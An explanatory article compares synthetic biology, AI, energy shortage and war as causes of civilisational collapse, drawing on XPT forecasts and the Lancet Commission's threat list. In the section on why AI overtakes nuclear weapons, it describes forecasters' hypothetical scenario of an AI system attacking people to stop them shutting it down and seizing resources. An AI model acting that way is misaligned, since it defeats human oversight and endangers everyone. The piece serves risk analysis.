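# Synthetic biology, AI, energy shortage and war compared as possible causes of civilisational collapse

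## What are the four threats, and what would count as collapse?

Civilisational collapse is a rapid, lasting and widespread loss of the institutions and supply systems that keep most people alive. It may or may not end in human extinction. Scholars and public figures have proposed synthetic biology, artificial intelligence (AI), energy shortage and war as possible causes, often together. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews academic work on what could kill everyone, including engineered organisms, AI, nuclear war and resource depletion. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, signed a statement that asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Fortune, 2023), but did not mention energy.

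All four threats come from human activity, which makes their risks harder to estimate than those of asteroids or volcanoes. For natural dangers, researchers can draw on the geological record and on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one such calculation, which puts the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year. No comparable record exists for an engineered virus or an advanced AI system, so the published figures rest largely on expert judgement.

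### What each threat covers

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms, or the redesign of existing ones. Most of this work is harmless. The danger comes from engineered pathogens, which are viruses or bacteria altered to spread more easily or kill more often. They could escape from a laboratory or be used as weapons. An engineered pathogen that destroyed staple crops would also count, even if it never infected a person. This category excludes natural pandemics, although they provide much of the evidence about how societies cope with disease.

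The AI threat has three parts. Misuse means a person uses a system to cause harm, for instance to attack hospital networks or help design a weapon. Failure means a system makes mistakes where mistakes can kill people, such as when controlling a power grid. Loss of control means AI systems pursue aims that people can no longer correct or stop. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes loss of control as the most discussed AI scenario and the one with the most direct link to extinction. He adds that many leading researchers think such an outcome highly unlikely.

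Energy shortage covers events on different timescales. A grid can fail within hours, an embargo or blockade can cut off fuel for months, and the depletion of fuels and other resources takes decades. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges a direct path from resource depletion to full extinction implausible, but thinks depletion could leave civilisation much less able to withstand other shocks. He also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who argued in 2003 that a breakdown in power and food supplies would quickly make cities uninhabitable. Energy shortage is therefore a more plausible cause of collapse than of extinction.

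War includes conventional and nuclear war. Conventional war kills and displaces people and wrecks the services they depend on, mostly in and around the countries that fight. Nuclear war also endangers everyone else through nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the climate and crops fail for years. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

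The boundaries between the four threats depend partly on how they are classified. In October 2026 an expert panel, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, published a list of 17 threats, which NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act* gives in full. The list has separate entries for nuclear conflict, conventional conflict, malicious use of AI and naturally occurring pandemics. It has no separate entry for engineered pathogens, which are included under AI as weapons that AI might help to develop. Energy shortage is not on the list. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the panel included loss of control among the ways malicious use of AI could do harm, although an AI system could escape its makers' control without a malicious user. The panel also counted the launch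 of nuclear weapons by AI as a form of nuclear conflict.

A virus designed with the help of AI and released during a war could be classed under biology, AI or war, so adding up separate estimates for the three may count it more than once. The overlap is greatest in AI-enabled biology, meaning biological work in which AI systems supply knowledge, planning or design.

### What has to be lost

Scholars of past societies disagree about how much a society has to lose before it has collapsed. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a political process in which a society loses a substantial part of its sociopolitical structure within a few decades. His definition doesn't require any deaths. Jared Diamond, in his popular 2005 book on the subject, defined collapse as a drastic fall in either population or political, economic or social complexity,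 so long as the loss covered a considerable area and lasted a long time.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets a more demanding test for collapse. A society must undergo political fragmentation or state failure, along with a fairly fast and enduring loss of capital and "systems identity", roughly the features that make it recognisably the same society as before. Mass death may follow from such a collapse but is not required.

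How much history can teach us about collapse depends on how collapse is defined. Tainter regarded the fall of the Western Roman Empire as the best-known case in the West, while other historians argue that Roman society changed form without collapsing. Scholars disagree in the same way about the Maya, whose language and culture survived after the lowland cities were abandoned. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt went further, arguing that no political system has ever completely ended. His strict definition leaves no past cases from which to estimate how often collapse happens, whereas Tainter's includes many. But those cases were societies of farmers, most of whom could feed themselves without a functioning state. A modern city cannot feed itself for long without one, which is why the definition should include supply systems as well as governments.

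### Collapse, catastrophe and extinction

Forecasters mostly ask about deaths, because deaths are easier to count than failed institutions. The forecasts most relevant to the four threats come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its organisers defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's people within five years. That is at least 800 million deaths in a population of about 8 billion.

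Other writers use different thresholds. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes an earlier proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. Kemp and colleagues reserve the term "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of 25% of humanity together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and call a 10% loss "decimation". They admit that both percentages are partly arbitrary, but intend 10% to represent a loss with some historical precedent and 25% to represent one without.

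The highest of these thresholds is 200 times the lowest, so the label alone is a poor guide to the size of an event. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, or 1–5% of the world's population, according to estimates collected by ÓhÉigeartaigh. It was a global catastrophe by the 10-million standard but not by the XPT's.

The XPT's organisers defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000, so 4,000 survivors would still count as extinction in their tournament.

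An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, irreversible collapse or lasting oppression. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it has drawn criticism because people disagree about which futures are worth having. Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition "deeply ambiguous" and prefer to work with deaths and disrupted systems. Forecasts of deaths are also easier to check, because people can estimate whether 800 million have died but can't measure whether humanity has permanently lost its potential.

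An event can meet one of these definitions but not the others. Only the first case below is real, and the answers use the XPT's thresholds.

| Event | Collapse | Global catastrophe | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic of 1918 | No | No | No | No |
| War that kills 10% of humanity in two years while most states keep working | No | Yes | No | No |
| Worldwide failure of power and food supply, with the deaths spread over 30 years | Yes | No | No | Only if recovery never comes |
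| Infection that makes everyone permanently infertile | Probably, as the population ages | No | Yes, within about a century | Yes |
| World dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow | No | No | No | Yes |

The infertility case is more plausible than it looks, since ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions extremely high rates of infertility as one way a disease could in principle end the species. The supply failure matters most for comparing causes of collapse, because an energy shortage might produce one, and a forecaster asked only about 10% of humanity dying within five years would have no reason to include it. A low forecast of catastrophe from a threat is therefore weak evidence that the threat could not cause a collapse.

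### Likelihood, severity and expected loss

Likelihood is the chance that an event happens in a stated period, and severity is the harm it does if it happens. Two people who agree on both can still rank two threats in opposite orders if one sorts by likelihood and the other by severity. The two measures can differ widely. An editorial that accompanied the Lancet Commission's findings on nuclear war and AI described the likelihood of both dangers as low and the possible harm as an apocalypse, as quoted by Common Dreams.

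Expected loss combines the two by multiplying them. Take two invented threats. The first has a 10% chance of killing 10 million people, and the second has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion:

- first threat: 0.10 × 10,000,000 = 1,000,000 expected deaths
- second threat: 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths

The first threat is a hundred times as likely as the second, but the second has eight times the expected loss. If the true chance of the second event were 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000, the expected losses would be equal, and at any lower chance the first threat's would be larger. Experts allow for an eightfold error in such estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) contains some of the best-known estimates in the field, claims only "the right order of magnitude" (a factor of ten) for them.

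Expected loss is also an average that will never be observed. The second threat has an expected loss of 8 million deaths, but it would kill either everyone or no one. When probability estimates are this poor, some analysts prefer decision rules that don't use them. Kemp and colleagues point to the minimax criterion, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes. It would direct attention to the second threat however small its chance, provided the chance was real, but it doesn't help choose between two threats that could both kill everyone.

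The sum also involves a moral choice, since it counts only the people alive when the event happens. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations, would add everyone who might have been born afterwards, which makes extinction worse than any disaster from which people recover. Their critics reply that concern for hypothetical lives can draw attention away from catastrophes already under way.

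### From a yearly risk to a long-run risk

Published estimates cover periods of anything from one year to a century, so they need converting before anyone can compare them. If an event has the same chance *p* of happening in every year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance that the event happens at least once is whatever remains:

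long-run risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 1% a year, the risk over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is 1 − 0.99^74, or about 52%. Multiplying 1% by 74 gives 74%, which is too high because it counts each future in which the event happens twice as two. The difference is negligible for very small risks. A natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year comes to about 1 in 8,700 a century by either method.

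Rearranging the formula gives a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*n*), where *R* is the risk over the whole period of *n* years. A 4% risk over 78 years is therefore about 0.05% a year, or 1 in 2,000.

Scientific American's *Laying Odds on the Apocalypse*, an older magazine feature, shows what can go wrong without this step. It gave a killer pandemic a one-in-two chance over 30 years, and a solar storm strong enough to knock out power grids over much of the world a one-in-20 chance over 15 years. These odds make the pandemic look ten times as likely, but they cover different periods. Converted to yearly risks, they are about 2.3% and 0.34%, a ratio of less than seven. Over 74 years, they are 82% and 22%, a ratio of less than four. Converting the original odds does not make them more reliable, and the disease specialist whom the magazine consulted declined to predict when a pandemic might strike.

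Both directions of the formula assume that the risk is the same every year and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. These assumptions suit solar storms better than AI or synthetic biology, where what people can do changes quickly. If the risk changes, the calculation multiplies together the chances of avoiding the event in each year. Suppose a threat carries a risk of 0.1% a year until 2063 and 1.9% a year from then until 2100. The chance that the event happens by 2100 is about 53%, almost the same as with a steady risk of 1% a year, but the chance that it happens before 2063 is only about 4%, compared with 31% at the steady rate.

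## Which threat do forecasters think is most likely to cause a catastrophe?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters, who have a track record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, thought nuclear weapons were the most likely single cause of a global catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was the most likely cause of extinction. The tournament's AI experts gave AI a higher chance of causing either outcome than its nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons.

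### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. Some had earned the title in a 2015 study, and others had been among the top performers in the company's later short-range tournaments. The organisers found experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Williams warns in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the biorisk experts are unlikely to represent their field, because the organisers wanted some people with an interest in existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives such risks unusual attention, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Both figures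 come from the tournament's full report, as quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Participants worked in four stages, first making forecasts on their own and writing down their reasons. They later joined teams, and each team wrote a shared document giving the best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower ones, and the main points of disagreement. Experts and superforecasters also read and challenged each other's arguments. Everyone could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

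The XPT's organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasoning and rewarded accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. For questions beyond 2030, the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions were closest scored highest. This method rewards accuracy about the risks themselves only if careful forecasters tend towards the truth.

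### The forecasts for 2100

The table gives the median (middle) answer in each group. The AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up that part of the results with the organisers. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute and the biological ones from Williams. "Other natural causes" means events such as asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
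|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – |
| All causes | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Most of the superforecasters answered every question, so their columns come close to a ranking by one group. The expert columns combine forecasts by 13 nuclear experts, about 30 AI experts and seven biorisk experts, with each group forecasting its own subject. People may choose a field because they think it dangerous, which would raise the experts' estimates of that risk. There is little sign of this for nuclear catastrophe, where nuclear experts and experts from other fields both gave a median of 8%. For nuclear extinction, however, the other experts' median was 0.19%, about a third of the nuclear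 experts'.

The experts' extinction figures don't fit Williams's claim that every group in the tournament ranked biological risk below both AI and nuclear risk. The biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction, while the nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons a 0.55% chance.

### Why AI overtakes nuclear weapons

Dividing each extinction forecast by the matching catastrophe forecast roughly shows how often forecasters expected a catastrophe to end in extinction. For the superforecasters, the ratio is about 1 in 54 for nuclear weapons, 1 in 80 for engineered pathogens and 1 in 6 for AI. For the experts, it is about 1 in 15, 1 in 3 and 1 in 4, respectively. A ratio of two medians can differ from the median of individual ratios, but the gap between AI and nuclear weapons is large enough to need explaining.

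Many forecasters thought it would be hard to kill even a tenth of humanity with nuclear weapons, because it would take either a large number of them aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter. Some therefore ruled out terrorists as a cause, since they could hardly acquire hundreds of warheads. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, but only a 0.5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by then.

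Killing nearly everyone would be harder still. A war between great powers would probably strike the Northern Hemisphere more than the Southern, and forecasters saw no reason for anyone to target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. The XPT defines extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, so the risk depends heavily on nuclear winter, which could reach places that no missile would. Some forecasters believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. The experts' forecast was twice as high as the superforecasters' for catastrophe and seven times as high for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

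The historical record did little to settle the chance of war. Most forecasters who looked for a base rate, the frequency of such events in the past, answered zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of the world's people. Others counted every hostile use, which gives one or two events in 77 years. One team observed that the choice could change the forecast by a factor of ten or more. Some of those who started from zero used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If an event has not happened in *n* years, then 3/*n* is roughly the highest yearly risk that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

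3 / 77 ≈ 3.9% a year

At that rate, a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 would be about 95% likely. The superforecasters' estimate of 4% for the whole period is equivalent to about 1 in 2,000 a year. Both rates are compatible with 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, so the superforecasters used judgement to choose a figure so far below the ceiling. Forecasters with higher estimates tended to give more weight to Cold War near misses.

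On AI, participants first had to decide whether sufficiently advanced systems would exist in time. Sceptics thought that existing methods would need breakthroughs and pointed to the poor record of predictions about AI. Others pointed out that progress had already been faster than forecast. The sceptics also argued that an AI system would have little to gain from hunting down millions of people in remote places who posed no threat to it.

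Their opponents described how an AI system might harm everyone by attacking people to keep them from shutting it down, using up resources that they need to live, or altering the environment to suit its own purposes, for instance by lowering temperatures. Such changes would affect the tundra and the islands too. An AI system could also keep harming survivors after its first attack, whereas nuclear attacks stop when the war ends, even if their effects on the climate last for years. This would explain why forecasters who thought an AI catastrophe less likely than a nuclear one still thought it more likely to kill everyone.

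After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered.) The superforecasters' low estimate is therefore partly due to doubts about when AGI will arrive. Even when they assumed it would arrive by 2070, they thought extinction only a sixth as likely as the experts did.

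### The deadline changes the order too

A forecast for 2100 doesn't show when the forecasters expected the danger to come. In the same two accounts, the median forecasts for earlier dates are higher for nuclear weapons than for AI at first, but the gap narrows over time.

| Forecast | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters: nuclear | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters: AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
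| Catastrophe, experts: nuclear | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe, experts: AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters: nuclear | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction, superforecasters: AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, experts: nuclear | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Extinction, experts: AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Even the experts thought nuclear weapons were nearly three times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was the more likely cause by 2050. These forecasts could be a reason to put war first when planning for the next few years, but to put AI first when trying to prevent extinction over the whole century.

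Participants ranked the threats differently again when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI risk the largest share in every case except the superforecasters' final answer on the $50 billion, which put nuclear risk first. Hadshar's explanation is that superforecasters thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total, but considered AI risk underfunded at current spending levels.

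### Where the biological figures come from

The organisers kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because they were concerned that a written debate about how a disease might kill billions could help someone cause such an outbreak (an information hazard). Participants answered these questions in two surveys, one before and one after the tournament, without giving reasons.

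The biological figures for 2100 come from the second survey. Fourteen biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, answered the first survey, but only seven answered the second, so the 1% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens is the median of seven estimates. Between the surveys, the superforecasters cut their estimate to about a tenth of what it had been, while the experts raised theirs slightly.

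Participants in the main tournament did debate a smaller disaster, in which a pathogen kills more than 1% of the world's people within five years. Superforecasters gave this a 4% chance of happening with an engineered pathogen and 3.63% with a natural one, while biorisk experts gave 10.25% and 8.14%. Teams most often put the historical rate of natural outbreaks this deadly at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' forecast for natural pathogens was less than a fifth of that, and in their notes, teams most often mentioned modern medicine and other technology that helps people respond to outbreaks.

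Engineered pathogens have no such record. Most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create, but members disagreed about how hard it is to make one that is both highly lethal and easily spread. Many also doubted that a state or terrorist group would choose a weapon that nobody can aim when bombs and poisons are available.

The biorisk experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They expected fewer biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 than the superforecasters did, and their median forecast was zero both for attacks by states and for attacks by anyone else. Yet they thought a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 was almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction 100 times as likely. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to catastrophe,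 or that they had in mind routes the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The later deadline may also explain some of the difference, if they expected most of the danger after 2050.

### What is left over for energy shortage

The XPT had no question about energy shortage as a cause of catastrophe. It could only count towards the forecast for all causes, which the organisers asked for separately. The superforecasters' medians for the named causes add up to a little less than that total:

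4 + 2.13 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.05 = 7.98%

That leaves 1.07 percentage points of the 9.05% for energy shortage, climate change, conventional war and anything else. The superforecasters' median for energy shortage alone could still be higher than 1.07%, because the medians for separate threats do not have to add up to the median for the total. Suppose three forecasters consider two threats. One gives them 9% and 1%, another gives 1% and 9%, and the third gives 1% to each. The median for each threat is 1%, so the medians add up to 2%, but the forecasters' totals are 10%, 10% and 2%, which have a median of 10%.

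The other columns show that this subtraction is unreliable. For extinction, the superforecasters' named causes add up to 0.47% out of 1%, which leaves more than half unexplained. The experts' catastrophe figures for just four causes add up to 23.85%, more than their 20% for all causes together. The leftover percentage point should therefore not be read as an estimate of energy risk, and it excludes slow breakdowns.

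### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Individual forecasts vary enormously around the medians. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted participants' extinction forecasts for 2100 into yearly risks, excluding answers of exactly zero. Converted back to the whole period, the middle 90% of forecasts run from about 1 in a million to 37% for AI, and from about 1 in 140,000 to 4% for nuclear war. At the low end of these ranges, nuclear extinction is more likely than AI extinction, the reverse of the order in the medians.

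Seven of 163 participants put the chance of AI causing extinction at zero, and ten of 161 did the same for nuclear weapons. Most of them were superforecasters. Taken literally, a forecast of zero means complete certainty that the threat will not cause extinction in the rest of the century, but Grilo supposes that these forecasters meant an extremely small number.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people who gave a high figure for one threat tended to give high figures for the others. How high a forecast is therefore depends partly on how dangerous the forecaster thinks the world is in general. This is another reason to trust the order of the threats in the superforecasters' columns more than a comparison between AI experts' and nuclear experts' figures.

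The way a question is asked can affect estimates even more than who answers it. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of the chance of extinction by a factor of about a million. One of its employees gave a personal opinion that the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, because they were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view.

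*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of debate, neither camp had materially changed the other's views.

Forecasters who did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, gave lower forecasts of extinction by AI. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among AI experts, it was 0.24% for the top fifth, which was only five people, compared with 3% for the whole group. If skill at predicting opinions carries over to predicting events, the true risk is more likely to be near the low end. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters got their better scores by predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another.

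Testing long-range forecasts directly takes decades. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts about national borders and nuclear-weapon status made in 1988 and 1997, some of which nobody could fully check until 2022. In the XPT, only the short-range questions have begun to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions, and the largest surprises concern AI.

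| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four things happened. The experts came closer, but they also expected slower progress. Both groups expected faster progress on clean energy than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. That rule had an advantage because many questions were about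 unlikely events that did not occur.

The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and views about the long-run risks, so the results give little reason to prefer either side's extinction forecasts. However, they do make the superforecasters' ranking for catastrophe less secure. Assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' extinction forecast more than fourfold, and their AI catastrophe forecast would have to rise only 1.9 times, from 2.13% to 4%, to match their forecast for nuclear weapons. The conditional questions covered only extinction, so it is unknown how much the catastrophe forecast would have changed. Still, people who have learned that AI is advancing faster than they expected could rank it first without changing their minds about how dangerous it is.

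### Estimates before and after the tournament

Two earlier sets of estimates are still often cited. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed specialists in global catastrophic risk in 2008, and Toby Ord estimated the risks himself in *The Precipice* (2020), at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, which includes more outcomes than extinction, by 2120. The other columns below are all for extinction by 2100.

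| Cause | 2008 survey | Ord, 2020 | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Pathogens | 2.05% | 3.3% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 19% | about 17% | 1% | 6% |

AI leads in every column, but by widely varying margins. Ord puts AI 100 times above nuclear war and the superforecasters put it only five times above, although Hadshar writes that the two agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks. They differ even more over pathogens. Only the superforecasters put pathogens below nuclear weapons, and their figures make pathogens about a sixth as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas Ord considers them about 33 times as dangerous.

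The specialists in the 2008 survey also put the chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people at 5%, the same as for extinction. Their figures therefore implied no chance of an AI disaster that killed a billion people without causing extinction. The XPT forecasters thought such a disaster was more likely than extinction, though they too expected AI to be harder to survive than nuclear war.

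Later surveys have again covered single threats. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and biosecurity specialists how much particular advances in AI would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Neither survey compares the threats with each other, and because their questions differ, their results can't safely be used to rank the threats.

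All these numbers face objections that better recruitment or scoring would not remove. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that some events are so rare that there is little evidence about them, others have never happened, and others would come from several threats interacting in ways that are hard to model. He refers readers to Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) for an analysis of the methods. He thinks it reasonable to regard Ord's figures as partly guesswork, and notes that David Thorstad has criticised those for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high. Another study he cites describes the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens only as "extremely low", without ruling it out.

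Even the upper bound on the risk of natural extinction, which has the most data behind it, is disputed. Seth Baum objected in 2023 that the long survival of the genus *Homo* doesn't show how natural disasters would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Cities that depend on distant farms and power stations could suffer far more from a volcanic eruption than scattered bands of hunters did.

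## Why do published risk rankings put the threats in different orders?

Published rankings disagree largely because they measure different things. The XPT's organisers asked for the chance that a threat would kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly everyone, by a given date. Other comparisons use years of healthy life, a severity score, or the worst case that a government thinks it should prepare for. They look ahead between one and 75 years. They also differ on whether an engineered virus belongs under disease, weapons or AI.

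### How the Lancet Commission chose its 17 threats

The Lancet Commission compared threats by how much healthy life people could save by acting on them. Its chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. They presented the findings in Berlin in October 2026.

The commissioners started with hundreds of possible threats and used IHME's analysis of risks in 204 countries and territories. According to Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future*, a threat could enter the list only if it imposed a large burden of ill health and there was some means of reducing that burden.

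The commissioners set the threshold for the first condition at 1 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) between 2025 and 2100. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. COVID-19 caused about 500 million DALYs, so a threat had to do about as much harm as two such pandemics to meet the condition.

Accounts differ on which disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) count towards the billion. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) quotes Kanem, who spoke at the launch of the burden in the commission's reference scenario, its baseline forecast. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) describes it as the burden that people could avoid. The two readings could produce different lists, because a threat might cause great harm but very little that is preventable.

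Seventeen threats qualified. The commissioners gave two of them, nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI, special status because of their "extinction potential". Of the other 15 on NDTV's list, seven concern people's general health and habits: obesity, smoking, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, poor mental health, childhood malnutrition and unhealthy ageing. Natural pandemics and drug-resistant infections are also on the list. The other six are climate change, air pollution, conventional war, shrinking international health aid, income inequality and poor education. Asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions could also cause extinction, but the commissioners left them out because they are so unlikely this century.

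The commissioners modelled a plausible best case and a plausible worst case for each threat and scored it by the difference in DALYs, which they call the "amenable" burden. For climate change, the best case was about 1.8°C of warming, the worst was 4.4°C, and the difference was 1.89 billion DALYs. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) notes that this figure covers only direct harms such as extreme heat and air pollution. The figure omits displacement, drought and effects on mental health, so climate change's score is low partly because its other effects are hard to measure.

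News reports give scores for six of the 17 threats:

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

The commission therefore put the threats in two different orders. Its threat pyramid diagram separates the two threats with extinction potential from the rest. When the threats are ranked by avoidable DALYs, at least three of the "less dramatic" ones come ahead of both. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* quotes an accompanying editorial as saying that ranking was not the aim. The article also describes AI's burden as about equal to obesity's, but obesity's is more than twice as large.

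The scores cannot be added up either, because the commissioners calculated each one separately. A person whose poor education and low income both damage their health would count under both threats.

### What 10.4 billion DALYs means

The figures for AI and nuclear conflict combine impact with probability, according to the Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years*. They therefore already account for how unlikely these events are, and represent the part of the expected loss that action could prevent.

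A rough calculation supports this. If AI killed all 8 billion people alive today, and each would otherwise have had about 40 more years of healthy life, the loss would be:

8 billion × 40 = 320 billion DALYs

That is 30 times the commission's figure for AI, and more than the 246 billion DALYs the commission's baseline forecast gives for all disease and injury worldwide from 2025 to 2100. A score of 10.4 billion for a threat that could kill everyone only makes sense if the commissioners multiplied the harm by a small probability.

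The 133 million deaths that the commission says action against nuclear conflict could avert are likewise an expected toll, not an estimate of how many people a nuclear war would kill. A 4% chance of a war that kills 3.3 billion people gives about that number, and so does a 13% chance of one that kills a billion. The commission's DALY figure is about 70 per death, which is more years than most people alive today have left to live. It presumably includes illness and injury among survivors, or assumes that many of the dead would be children.

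Weighting by probability puts obesity and nuclear war on the same scale, but it hides a difference in the evidence. Obesity already harms people in every country, and researchers can measure the harm. According to CNN, the commissioners cautioned that no malicious AI event of "truly global magnitude" has happened, so the AI figure is theoretical. A 20% error in the obesity figure would be large, while the AI figure could be wrong by a factor of ten because nobody knows the odds.

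### Where the commission got its odds

Anderson traces the commission's probabilities for AI to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The commissioners had no historical record to model, so they relied on expert opinion and superforecasters. They report that superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% and AI specialists put it at 3%. These are the XPT's medians from 2022, with 0.38% rounded up. Press coverage also attributes odds of 2.1% and 12% for an AI catastrophe to the commission, and these match the tournament's figures too.

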